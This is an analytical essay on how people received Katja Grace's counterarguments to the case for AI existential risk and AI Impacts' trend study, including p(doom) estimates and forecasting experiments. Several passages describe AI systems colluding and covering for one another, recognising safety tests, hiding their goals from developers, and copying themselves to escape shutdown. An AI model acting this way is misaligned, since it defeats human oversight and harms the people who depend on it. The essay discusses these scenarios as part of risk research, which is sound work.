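### Corporations, and the conversation between Erdil and Fernandez

In her final objection, Grace replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout the basic case. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do things no individual can. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to destroy the world, but people generally regard them as a manageable problem. If corporations are safe because they consist of humans, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough, then anyone making the argument about AI ought to state those conditions and show that AI doesn't meet them.

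Jenner and Treutlein named some differences between corporations and AI. A corporation contains a small fraction of humanity, its members only partly share its aims, and it loses a great deal to poor coordination. It also has no clear way to become more powerful than everybody else, while AI can keep improving. These differences answer Grace's objection, but they make Jenner and Treutlein's case depend more on how far AI will improve and how well AI systems will coordinate.

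The comparison becomes less reassuring once corporations own the AI. The commenter who distinguished the two claims about takeoff said many of his worries about a slow takeoff involved AI "supercharging" companies with bad objectives. Companies are also developing the most capable AI, and competition gives them a reason to continue even when each would prefer more time. People have kept corporations under some control partly because corporations need human employees, who can refuse orders or report crimes, but a company that runs on AI would need fewer employees.

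Coordination was also the first subject of the recorded conversation between Fernandez and Erdil, whom Epoch AI lists as a former researcher. Fernandez admired Grace's post and Erdil didn't, though Erdil was less worried about AI. Erdil thought companies are too disorganized to maximize profit in any meaningful sense, but that AI systems might coordinate far better. Two of them could create a successor that pursues a mix of their goals in agreed proportions. The originals could then shut down, each confident that the successor would serve its goals well enough.

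Fernandez doubted that AI systems would coordinate so easily, because the first superintelligent ones may be giant neural networks that understand their own workings about as badly as people understand theirs. They then couldn't prove to each other that they would keep a bargain, and they would have the same difficulty giving a successor the right goals as human developers have with them. Erdil replied that a neural network might pass on its goals to a similar network more easily than people do, and might know how to repeat the process that made it. The two left the question open, though Fernandez agreed that AI systems would plausibly coordinate better than companies.

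Most of the rest was about reliability. Erdil said that AlphaGo, trained only to win, makes apparently random moves once it is far ahead, so it is a poor guide for someone who wants the best move. He also described an attempt by the safety group Redwood Research to stop a language model from continuing stories in ways that involved somebody being injured. The attempt almost always worked, but the group couldn't make it reliable enough. Erdil thought no existing system was reliable enough to trust with great power.

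Fernandez said he would be much happier if 99.9999 percent of an AI's actions were good than if all of them served an awful plan. This didn't reassure Erdil, because people will run many powerful systems on many decisions. If the chance of a bad mistake is one in a million per decision, a million independent decisions have a 63 percent chance of including at least one such mistake. But Erdil didn't expect most failures to leave the future worthless. He imagined AI that usually does what people expect and occasionally does something very harmful, after which people might have to compromise with it.

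Erdil and Fernandez largely agreed about takeoff. Neither expected a single project to build something godlike overnight, and Erdil said Grace's post would not persuade anyone who did. Fernandez expected a period with many different AI systems, followed by some that plan and coordinate well enough to take over together. Like Jenner and Treutlein, he didn't think a gradual start meant the outcome would be safe. Erdil objected that Grace had relied on AI systems having many different goals without considering how easily they might combine.

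### What would settle the disagreements

The pictures Grace drew for each gap, and the replies to them, suggest what to look for:

| Question | Sign that the gap is real | Sign that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do groups matter more than individual ability? | Extra copies of an AI soon add little to research | One developer's AI privately builds technology well ahead of everyone else's |
| Can people with tools keep pace? | They match independent AI on long, important projects | Removing the person improves the work as well as the speed |
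| Will distrust hold AI back? | Buyers choose weaker systems that they can check | Buyers give sensitive jobs to systems that they can't check |
| Is headroom limited? | AI persuasion and planning level off just above the best humans | They keep improving, and defenders with AI fall behind |
| Do other advantages beat intelligence? | AI without property or rights gains no lasting influence | AI acquires money and allies despite the restrictions |
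| Is conquest rarely worthwhile? | AI with modest goals ignores cheap chances to gain power | It takes them |
| Will AI's own schemes get little labour? | Audits find almost no effort going into them | That share grows as AI does more work |
| Will growth be slow? | Each doubling of research speed takes longer than the last | Each takes less time |
| Will AI systems fail to collude? | They report one another's misconduct, even that of copies | They cover for one another |
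| Are corporations a fair comparison? | AI systems quarrel and waste effort as departments do | Large groups of them reliably pursue one aim |

Researchers can help settle the dispute about slow progress by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of AI still work on the next. If they repeatedly do, the yearly risk is probably falling. But extra years help little if each generation needs new methods and developers discover this only after releasing it.

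The signs about conquest and collusion are the hardest to interpret, because an AI waiting for a better chance behaves just like one with no interest in power. Researchers can offer an AI what looks like a safe opportunity and see whether the AI takes it, but a sufficiently capable AI may recognize the test. Good behaviour is therefore stronger evidence in systems too weak to recognize the test, which are also the systems least able to take over.

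## Where the two works were cited, answered or passed over

LessWrong's moderators curated both the trend study and the counterarguments, so both had readers. The response can be interpreted in three ways. The community may have listened to Grace's criticism and answered it, or praised it and carried on as before. It may also have treated her as it would any colleague who shares its concern about AI risk, in which case her reception would be little evidence of how it treats people who don't.

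### How readers remembered the trend study

The moderator who curated Grace's 2020 summary of the trend study wrote "I'm blown away" and praised the range of trends, the amount of data and the clear writing. The moderator called the results fascinating for thinking about AI but drew no conclusion about AI from them. The only lesson the moderator offered was a joke about looking out for discontinuities near large objects and Isambard Kingdom Brunel.

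Most comments suggested more things to measure, such as shipping containers, lamps and steel. One reader urged the team to have historians do some of the work. A researcher on the project replied that sources from before about 1700 were usually too vague or contradictory to show a trend, and that the team had consulted specialists only to check its findings. Another reader suspected the researchers were asking a poor question, and wondered why they thought a "cabinet of curiosities" would tell them anything useful.

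Two readers applied the idea to a new case, SpaceX's effect on the cost of reaching orbit. One denied that the company had caused a jump and linked to a graph of launch costs. The other thought the same graph showed SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket about 15 years ahead of the trend, enough to count as a discontinuity, and that the first reader had relied on a projection that included hypothetical future rockets. The answer depended on which trend line one drew, as it did for many entries in the study.

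About two years later, a reader reviewing the post was surprised at how badly they had misremembered it. They had remembered the finding as "discontinuities barely happen at all, maybe nukes, and even that's questionable". In fact, Grace had listed ten events that caused large, robust jumps, and nuclear weapons were among the clearest. The reviewer didn't know where the false impression came from, but one possible source is AI Impacts' own 2018 essay, which called the base rate of jumps extremely low.

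One person's memory is weak evidence, but this reviewer was interested enough to reread the post and write about it. The reviewer can hardly have been using the study's actual numbers to forecast AI between the two readings. Sempere had similarly complained that people in the 2021 takeoff discussion kept quoting a rate of big discontinuities far below the one he had found. Both errors make jumps look rarer than the research suggested, which would favor the gradualist view.

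The reviewer also thought that studying past trends had already contributed most of what it could to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and would rather see the researchers take up new questions. A specialist in the subject disagreed, saying that barely anyone in universities or in the community had studied past technological trends. They could both be right, since more work on a neglected subject might still add little to what is known about AI.

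### The forums respond to the counterarguments

The moderator who curated the counterarguments disagreed with most of them, or at least thought they left out major considerations already discussed on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The moderator promoted the post anyway because taking each argument seriously had helped them work out their own views. This explanation is more informative than a high vote total would be, since it distinguishes the value of reading the post from agreement with it.

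Jenner and Treutlein published their formal reply within a week. They too thought that most of the gaps already had answers or could be avoided. The claim that insiders had already discussed these points is partly right, but it doesn't always count against Grace. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy, cites Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which he posted to the Alignment Forum in 2018. So an insider had raised one of Grace's main doubts four years before she did. That makes her objection less original but doesn't answer it.

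Soares's whole response was a tweet with four points. Besides the remark about faces, he said that narrow systems without strong goals could exist but wouldn't matter, that ribosomes show thinking can unlock enormous powers, and that corporations don't add up to a superintelligence. He also praised Grace for saying what she thought, especially as it was "potentially locally unpopular". He said he might write more than a tweet if he were less busy, but probably wouldn't.

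He ran MIRI, so his view mattered more than most, and four assertions in a tweet can't settle a long argument. But answering the post properly would also take a lot of work. One EA Forum reader noted that it took 41 minutes to read, and a proper reply to sixteen gaps could easily run longer.

Some readers instead examined one step of the argument closely. Grace had used chess ratings to argue that people differ widely in ability, and one commenter objected that she was confusing general intelligence with skill at a particular task. Much of the difference between good and bad chess players comes from practice, so measuring how much intelligence contributes would require comparing players who have practised equally. The commenter found a paper in which most measures of cognitive ability had a correlation of about 0.24 with chess performance. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation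 between players that such a measure accounts for, which is only about 6 percent. This objection answers Grace because it identifies the faulty step and supplies a number, though it addresses only one piece of evidence under one gap.

Grace's post also led another researcher to publish a draft they had held back for three months. The draft, originally titled "What's up with humans with different values not wanting to kill each other?", questioned the idea that an AI's values must be perfect to avoid disaster. The researcher had given up on the point after failing to get it across, but reconsidered because of Grace's section on small differences in values. They agreed with her that many arguments about AI risk prove too much, but not with her argument about people using tools.

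Another commenter used Grace's own method against her, and suggested listing the obstacles to each world she had described in which a gap matters. The resulting list might make catastrophe look overwhelmingly likely.

On the EA Forum, the post's comparison between AI and corporations attracted more interest than its argument about faces. One reader had never seen the comparison before and thought it was terrific, and a discussion followed about whether effective altruists should work on controlling companies. Another reader called it the weakest argument in the post, and a third pointed out that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made the comparison in his book *Human Compatible*. On the Alignment Forum, one reader used the comparison against the post, saying that anyone who had warned against inventing corporations 500 years ago would by now have been proven correct, because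 companies are the ones racing to build AI.

Outside the forums, the economist Robin Hanson recommended AI Impacts' version of the essay on Twitter in December 2022. Hanson had been arguing with Yudkowsky about sudden takeoff since 2008, so his endorsement doesn't show that Grace persuaded anyone.

A later commenter on the Alignment Forum said the post was still one of the clearest and most comprehensive collections of counterpoints, and had sent people to it several times. The most useful parts for this commenter were the discussion of goal-directedness and the outline of the basic case that the post criticized.

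### Who cites the two works

A citation shows only that a writer knew of a work and thought it worth mentioning. Still, citations can show whether the two works reached people who weren't taking part in the forum discussions. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) can't help with the counterarguments, because he released it before Grace wrote them. Three later texts from academic philosophy give a mixed result:

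| Text | Trend study | 2022 counterarguments | Other work by AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Institute, research agenda, 2023 or later | Not cited | Cited as an example of threat modelling | Grace's essay on slowing down AI |
| Swoboda and colleagues, 2025 | Not cited | Not cited | None |
| Thorstad, 2026 | Not cited | Not cited | Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2022 |

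*Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* is a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford University. It defines threat models as rigorous explorations of a risk that AI might pose, and lists Grace's post alongside a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carlsmith's work. The institute wrote that it was just as interested in careful arguments against these risks as in arguments for them.

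The agenda also covers the question of how quickly AI systems are likely to improve. It cites six works there, including Davidson's model of takeoff, but not the trend study. The omission is understandable if the institute wanted research specifically about AI, since 36 of AI Impacts' 38 trends concern something else. That would be the same judgment Yudkowsky and Bensinger made when they said the history of other technologies was nearly irrelevant.

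In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed that newspapers and magazines often report criticism of the idea of existential risk from AI, but academics have hardly examined that criticism. To help correct this, they reconstructed three arguments and found all of them inadequate: that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, that reducing ordinary human failings would deal with the danger, and that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI before it is too late.

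None of these is one of Grace's gaps. The researchers considered only arguments from popular media, so they had no reason to look for hers. But this limit shows how easily work like hers can be overlooked, since it was too long and technical for a newspaper and didn't appear in an academic journal.

Grace's post would have been useful to Swoboda and colleagues in at least one place. They answer the argument about chances to intervene by saying that a superintelligence could make money on the financial markets, manipulate public opinion, hack into military networks and hide copies of itself before anybody switched it off. They assume an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost everything. Grace's doubts were mostly about AI slightly better than the best human, and for such a system each of those feats would need its own argument. Swoboda and colleagues' second reply, that people may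 fail to notice they are about to build something dangerous or fail to agree to stop, works whether or not the first dangerous AI is vastly superior to people.

### Similar objections in philosophy

Grace's questions have continued to interest philosophers who don't cite her. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the idea that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He separates three claims that people often run together:

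- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeed.

The case for existential risk needs the last claim, but Thorstad argues that people who defend the case have mostly supported the first. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

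Grace had used her wish for a good romance to make a related point about taking over the universe. She and Thorstad give different reasons, which together cover more than either does alone. Grace objects that conquest usually takes too much effort to be worthwhile, but this objection gets weaker as AI becomes more capable. Thorstad objects that an agent may have other values that rule conquest out, and a more capable agent could still have those values. His objection fails, however, if training doesn't give an AI such values.

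Thorstad also challenges mathematical arguments that AI systems would tend to seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show that most possible reward functions, which are rules that give each outcome a score, favour keeping options open. Their sense of "most" depends on reshuffling the scores among the outcomes.

Thorstad answers by supposing that he values helping an old lady cross the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. The four scores can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime scores highest. Adding more crimes would raise that share but wouldn't make him more likely to commit one, since his values came from his upbringing, not from a random shuffle. Grace had likewise doubted that a random goal was a good guide to the goals developers would produce, because they would train AI on human examples.

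Thorstad's evidence that training will produce decent values is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But commenters on Grace's post had discussed at length the problem that an AI may know what people value without caring about it. Thorstad acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that an AI with bad goals would have a reason to hide them. A deceptive system could therefore give the same reassuring answer as a safe one.

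Thorstad and Grace were both responding to the same few arguments by Bostrom and Carlsmith, and people who look for weak points in the same argument often find the same ones, so it would be wrong to conclude that Thorstad borrowed from Grace without credit. By 2023, philosophers in the Global Priorities Institute's agenda had also turned to Grace's first step. One of them, Elliott Thornley, wrote the essay *There are no coherence theorems*. At least in these texts, the objections have lasted longer in philosophy than Grace's statement of them.

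### AI Impacts' own catalogue

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young 2024), published two years after the counterarguments, is a snapshot of the reference page that Grace had been working towards. Each entry briefly summarises an argument and lists some counterarguments, and readers could vote on each in a poll. For eight of the ten arguments, Grace and Young name people who have discussed the argument favourably. Young thought it 80 percent likely, for each person named, that they endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation.

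The basic case is now only the first entry, called "competent non-aligned agents". The three objections listed against it all come from the 2022 post: AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans, superior competence may not beat every other form of power, and the same reasoning would apply to corporations. The next entry compares AI to a new species that will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. That entry reuses Grace's elephants as a counterexample, with beetles in place of the gnats.

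Most of the other entries don't depend on an AI that wants power. One is that events may speed up until people have no time to make meaningful choices. Another is that AI could give people so much power that those who get along today can impose futures that others would find catastrophic. The entry lists Grace herself among the people who have discussed this argument favourably. Someone could therefore accept all her objections to the basic case and still have reasons to worry. But Grace and Young warn that several of the ten entries describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different terms.

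The 2024 catalogue gives no answers to its counterarguments, including the comparison with corporations, which Jenner and Treutlein had replied to in October 2022. A short list has to leave things out, and its authors call the counterarguments "selected". Even so, Grace's own group repeated her objections two years later without the replies, which is relevant for a reader who suspects the community of praising her and changing nothing.

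### Weighing the three readings

The discussion of goals and values is the best evidence that the community heard and answered its critic. People there found real faults in Grace's argument about faces, and some came to understand it better than either side had at first. It is harder to defend the claim that the community heard and answered the whole post. Around the new year of 2023, van der Merwe and Stafforini interviewed Grace for *Future Matters*, their newsletter on existential risk and the long-term future. She said she hadn't heard a decisive argument either way on any of the weak points they had asked about.

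She also wanted numbers for almost every part of the case, above all for how strongly various pressures would push AI towards pursuing goals. She suspected that people around her tended to treat any such force as either infinite or zero. For instance, if AI could help to improve AI, they would expect the feedback loop to take over the world in seconds, although technology has long helped to produce more technology. The replies barely addressed this complaint, because nobody had the measurements.

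The second reading, that people praised Grace and carried on as before, fits the trend study better than the counterarguments. Readers enjoyed the study and proposed additions to it, but only Sempere and a few others made much use of its counts, and at least one careful reader forgot them. The people who expected a sudden takeoff thought the data were irrelevant, so even a perfect study would not have changed their minds.

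A reader who considered all sixteen counterarguments and found most of them unconvincing could reasonably have carried on as before. The moderator who curated the post described doing almost exactly that. But the second reading is right that readers reached their verdicts privately, so nobody produced an agreed list of which gaps had been filled and which remained. Grace told *Future Matters* that she was confused about why a community that loves explicit reasoning had taken so long to write out its central argument carefully. She tentatively thought that disagreement over such basic points weakened the case for AI risk and reflected poorly on the community, at least compared with an ideal one, though she wasn't sure any other community would have done much better.

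The third reading explains why the reception was warm. Grace was asking her colleagues to improve an argument, and nobody's job or funding depended on her point about thermostats. The newsletter followed its short summary of the counterarguments with a longer one of her essay in favour of slowing down AI, so readers could see that she wanted more done about the danger.

Still, Grace's reception shows something about dissent. Soares thought her post might be unpopular, and Grace said in the interview that there were "social pressures to have certain beliefs" about the probability of catastrophe, which made her trust her own estimate less. If she was right about the pressure, even a trusted colleague took a small risk by publishing. Her colleagues responded by promoting the post and arguing with it.

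The same issue of the newsletter also covers an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that people helped by short-sighted AI might well be able to compete against AI that has long-term goals, and that researchers should therefore work less on alignment in general. Although Barak and Edelman were not their colleagues, Van der Merwe and Stafforini summarized this argument fairly in a full paragraph. In Grace's case, they restated the argument she was criticizing, said that she had found weak points in it, and left the details to the interview.

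Thorstad would be a harder test of how AI safety researchers receive criticism than Grace. He thinks that doubts about existential risk may make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes, so AI safety researchers could lose some of their support by accepting his conclusions. The Global Priorities Institute cited his earlier paper against the intelligence explosion in its research agenda, but it had also published that paper in its own series, so he wasn't a complete outsider either.

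## Whether anyone's estimates changed

Grace's colleagues promoted and disputed her counterarguments, but that doesn't show anyone became less worried. Readers who stated their own p(doom) didn't say the post had changed it. A few people did report changing their minds about takeoff, though mostly by a little and usually for reasons other than AI Impacts' work.

### Readers of the counterarguments

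Two commenters on the post gave their own p(doom). Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, put his at 80 percent and thought an exercise like Grace's might raise people's estimates. A commenter called porby put his at about 45 percent and said the post captured why he wasn't more pessimistic. Neither said that the post had changed his estimate.

Porby was agreeing with a view he already held. He had presumably counted those reasons in his 45 percent estimate, so reading them gave him no cause to lower it. Dai's comment is a reminder that a list of objections can make a reader more confident in the view it disputes.

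No commenter on the EA Forum copy of AI Impacts' post reported changing their estimate either. One reader thought the arguments seemed good against a quick catastrophe but expected a slow one, in which agents that can do people's work but lack their values gradually outcompete them. They suggested a "positive cartel" of groups that would deal only with others who kept their values. Somebody with this worry could accept most of Grace's points and keep the same p(doom), because the worry doesn't depend on a sudden takeover.

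Another reader liked Grace's points about goal-directedness but "wouldn't be so certain that this makes Doom Scenarios less probable". They thought the points opened up other possibilities that too few people were researching. According to a further comment, it would be reassuring to have a robust way to specify goal-directedness that can't get out of control, or at least a tested account of which abilities current systems will and won't gain in the next one to three years. Grace had given reasons to doubt an argument, so her post couldn't meet that condition even if every doubt was sound.

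One reader of the AI Impacts post was already less worried than most of the community, mainly because of limits on computing. They expected chips to improve much more slowly than in the previous fifty years, and adding more chips doesn't fully make up for that. If 5 percent of a calculation has to run one step after another, extra processors can't make it more than 20 times faster. The reader also pointed out that computer scientists sometimes make great progress on a problem even when they have good reason to think a complete solution is impossible. AI might have similar barriers that nobody has found because nobody can state the problem precisely enough.

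A second reader answered that brains do much of their work in parallel and are still generally intelligent. The first replied that evolution took a very long series of steps to produce them. Neither reported a change of mind. AI has improved faster since 2024, which counts against any barrier that would have taken effect by now, but the first reader hadn't said when the barrier would take effect. Only part of this reasoning overlaps with Grace's gap about headroom, and the first reader already held it before commenting.

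### Changes of mind about takeoff

The clearest change on takeoff was Grace's. In 2020 she concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but she did not give before and after probabilities that AI progress would jump. Ngo moved slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff as a result of writing his own critique of the gradualist reply about human evolution. Both changes went against the gradualist view that people usually associate with AI Impacts.

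Sempere used the history of technology to estimate the probability of a discontinuity in AI progress. But he didn't say what his estimate would have been before he studied any trends, so we can't tell whether studying them changed it.

The community as a whole seems to have become less confident that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. By early 2020 William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many of the most prominent people were "no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments", meaning the older arguments that a single AI system would suddenly improve itself and take over. He also said he had no idea how common the different views were, so his remark is only an informed impression.

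AI Impacts' finished trend study can't have caused a shift that people were discussing before April 2020. Its 2018 essay could have contributed, but the work MacAskill mentioned was Christiano's. Christiano's essay came out the same week as AI Impacts', and someone who became more of a gradualist after reading both that week might not have known which to credit.

A person can become a gradualist without lowering their p(doom). Christiano had described a catastrophe in which many slightly misdirected AI systems gradually gain power and people end up with whatever is easy to measure. Someone who comes to expect this instead of a sudden catastrophe has changed their view of takeoff a great deal, but may think AI is just as likely as before to ruin the future.

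### Grace's own number

Grace had ended her 2022 post by calling existential risk a reasonable concern, but one she couldn't see as overwhelmingly likely. When van der Merwe and Stafforini asked her for a probability a few months later, she gave a "cached" answer of 7 percent, which she had worked out earlier by putting numbers on different parts of the argument and combining them. More recently, she had learned that she was good at forecasting when she just made numbers up. When she tried that on p(doom), she got something close to 7 percent, "maybe 10%", but she worried that her first answer had anchored her second.

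An invented example shows how somebody can find every step of an argument fairly plausible and still end up with a number like Grace's. Suppose the basic case has three steps, and each has a 41 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all three are true is

0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.07

If somebody then completely settles one step in favour of the basic case, the estimate rises from 7 to 17 percent, which is still well below one half because two steps remain uncertain. A known weakness of the method is that it counts only one route to disaster, so the probabilities of any others must be added.

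Grace's estimate was far from those of some of her readers. She put the probability of catastrophe at 7 percent, or odds of about 1 to 13, while Dai put it at 80 percent, or 4 to 1. To move from his estimate to hers, Dai would need evidence about 53 times as likely if AI goes well as if it ends in catastrophe. Few arguments are that strong, and a list of gaps that others might fill is unlikely to be one of them. Even a reader who took Grace's post very seriously might reasonably change their estimate by only a few percentage points.

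In the interview, Grace said her views had changed "embarrassingly little" since she joined the community in 2009. She had been very uncertain then, and she thought the arguments were much the same. But AI had improved faster than she had expected, the danger felt more real, and she was probably more worried. She felt that the risk should be scarier than 7 percent, though she didn't think her feelings were what made her good at forecasting.

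It isn't clear whether writing the counterarguments changed Grace's number. She didn't tell van der Merwe and Stafforini when she first arrived at 7 percent, or what she would have said before. She did say that one gap mattered a lot to her, namely how close an AI's values would come to human ones if developers tried to match them.

The face analogy is part of that gap, and her critics answered it well. But when Hear This Idea asked her about their answer in 2023, she wasn't sure she had read all the comments. She was "somewhat confused" by the objection about the most face-like picture, because she thought people would presumably choose the system that gives them what they want. She also said she felt most hopeful about the part of the argument that concerns AI's goals.

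So the replies don't seem to have changed Grace's mind on this point any more than her post changed Dai's or porby's. She said she hadn't thought the objection through, and an answer given in an interview is weak evidence of what she would conclude with more time. Still, she had published the post partly to get feedback, and half a year later she was unsure why one of the most thoroughly discussed replies was relevant.

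### Why she wanted to slow AI down

In December 2022 Grace argued that people worried about AI risk should consider trying to slow AI progress. According to van der Merwe and Stafforini's summary, she answered those who think this is hopeless partly by arguing that competition to build something valuable doesn't always prevent restraint. People have halted or drastically cut back other technologies, including human gene editing and nuclear energy, because of ethical or safety concerns.

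Shulman objected in the comments that governments and the public weren't yet willing to support safety measures much more modest than Grace's proposal. He likened it to climate activists in 1950 demanding an immediate ban on car sales after failing to get money for renewable energy. He thought today's measures against climate change had first required a great deal of evidence, scientific agreement and patient campaigning.

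Shulman's objection is about tactics, and it would apply whether p(doom) was 7 percent or 70. It is a good argument against making an immediate halt the community's main demand, but a weaker one against discussing one, because somebody has to start the slow persuasion he describes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems brought the idea to a wide public sooner than his comparison suggests.

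Wanting to slow AI down may seem odd for someone who had just listed sixteen weaknesses in the case for worrying about it. But 7 percent is a very high chance of losing most of humanity's future. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, r the share of that risk a slowdown would remove, L the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost of the slowdown. Slowing down is worth it when

p × r × L > C

Suppose a slowdown removes a tenth of the risk. With Grace's estimate of 7 percent, the slowdown is worth doing if a catastrophe would be more than about 143 times as bad as the slowdown. With Dai's 80 percent, the catastrophe would have to be more than 12.5 times as bad. Since the catastrophe includes human extinction, many people would consider both conditions easily met, and they could agree on the policy while disagreeing greatly about the danger. This calculation does not establish that a slowdown would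 remove a tenth of the risk, or any of it.

Grace's doubts also give her a reason to think slowing down could help. Many of the gaps she sees in the argument for AI risk are about quantities, such as how fast AI gains power and how much of the world's thinking it does. If those quantities decide whether things go well, people have a reason to keep them low. Someone who considers catastrophe nearly certain at any speed would expect a slowdown mainly to postpone it.

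Grace hadn't settled whether slowing down AI was good, however. She told Hear This Idea that she had been thinking most about that question and about what a slowdown should look like. She distinguished between delaying the start of training and delaying the release of finished systems. The difference could be important, because companies that delay only releases may have much more capable systems internally than outsiders know about.

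### Why the cause is hard to find

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than seven weeks after Grace posted her counterarguments to the forums, and millions of people soon had direct experience of a capable AI system. If someone's p(doom) changed between that September and the following January, ChatGPT is a far more obvious explanation than Grace's post.

ChatGPT may also have raised some people's estimates of the risk and lowered others'. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea said it seemed to understand what he wanted even when he didn't spell it out, and suggested that this might be a hopeful sign. Grace agreed that she had this kind of thing in mind when she argued that AI could learn human values from examples. But fast progress had also made her more worried over the years. If ChatGPT made some people more confident about AI's understanding and others more afraid of the speed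 of progress, the average estimate could have stayed the same while many individual estimates changed.

Grace's post also competed for readers' attention with several other new essays on the basic case, which van der Merwe and Stafforini covered in the same issue of their newsletter. Karnofsky argued that if companies kept using roughly their current methods and took no special precautions, they would build AI that behaved as if it had unintended aims and that would try to deceive and eventually disempower people. Researchers at DeepMind described a similar danger, in which a power-seeking AI emerges during training and hides its goals from its developers. The issue also covered Barak and Edelman's more reassuring essay.

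That one issue of the newsletter included new arguments for both more and less worry, along with Grace's interview and a summary of her slowdown essay. Its editors thought the most important event of the period was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest supporters of work on humanity's long-term future. His fall may have led some insiders to question beliefs they had adopted from the people around them, though nobody has shown that it affected their views on AI.

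Commenters are also a poor sample of readers. People who already agree with a post have an easy reason to comment, as porby did, and so do people who strongly object. Someone whose estimate falls from 30 percent to 27 percent has little reason to mention it. The social pressure Grace described could also discourage people from saying publicly that they had become less worried.

A short discussion in which nobody reports a change would prove little, even if the commenters were a random sample of readers. If one reader in 20 lowered their estimate because of the post, and all of them would say so if they commented, there would still be a 36 percent chance that none of 20 randomly chosen commenters had changed their mind. The comments are good evidence that the post did not persuade readers in large numbers, but they don't rule out a modest effect on a minority.

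### Asking people before and after

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to properly testing whether arguments change these estimates. Its researchers ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular threats. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates together. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3 percent.

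The tournament was nearly over by the time Grace posted to the forums. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe a more focused attempt in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In the spring of 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all specialists and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, discussed it online and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The researchers asked for each person's probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

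| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate fell by five percentage points, from 250 times the sceptics' estimate to about 167 times. When the researchers asked follow-up questions, many participants whose forecasts had changed didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard during the project, so the discussion may not explain the whole drop.

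The two groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the median worried participant gave 40 percent. Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon things could go wrong. This makes it harder to measure the influence of Grace's post by comparing p(doom) figures, because a person's answer may depend more on the period the question covers than on any of the sixteen gaps she identifies.

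The project tested eight weeks of reading and discussion as a whole, so its results don't isolate the effect of any single text, including Grace's. To measure the effect of her counterarguments, someone could randomly assign AI safety researchers to three groups. The first would read only the basic case, the second would also read Grace's counterarguments, and the third would read both and Jenner and Treutlein's reply. Everyone would answer the same questions about takeoff and p(doom) before reading, immediately afterwards and several months later. The third group matters because the counterarguments may lose their effect once readers see the reply.

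Such an experiment would also need enough people. With two groups of equal size and the usual statistical standards, the number required in each is roughly

n ≈ 15.7 × (s ÷ d)²

where d is the effect the researchers hope to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. Suppose reading Grace lowers p(doom) by 5 percentage points on average. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing the groups only at the end would take about 390 people in each. If the researchers also ask beforehand and compare how much each person changed, the standard deviation might be only 8 points, and about 40 people in each group would be enough.

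Repeated surveys of the same safety researchers could at least show when their estimates changed. AI Impacts' own surveys can't do this, because most respondents don't work on existential risk. Separating the effect of the forum posts from that of ChatGPT would have required asking the researchers for their estimates shortly before 14 October 2022 and again by 30 November.
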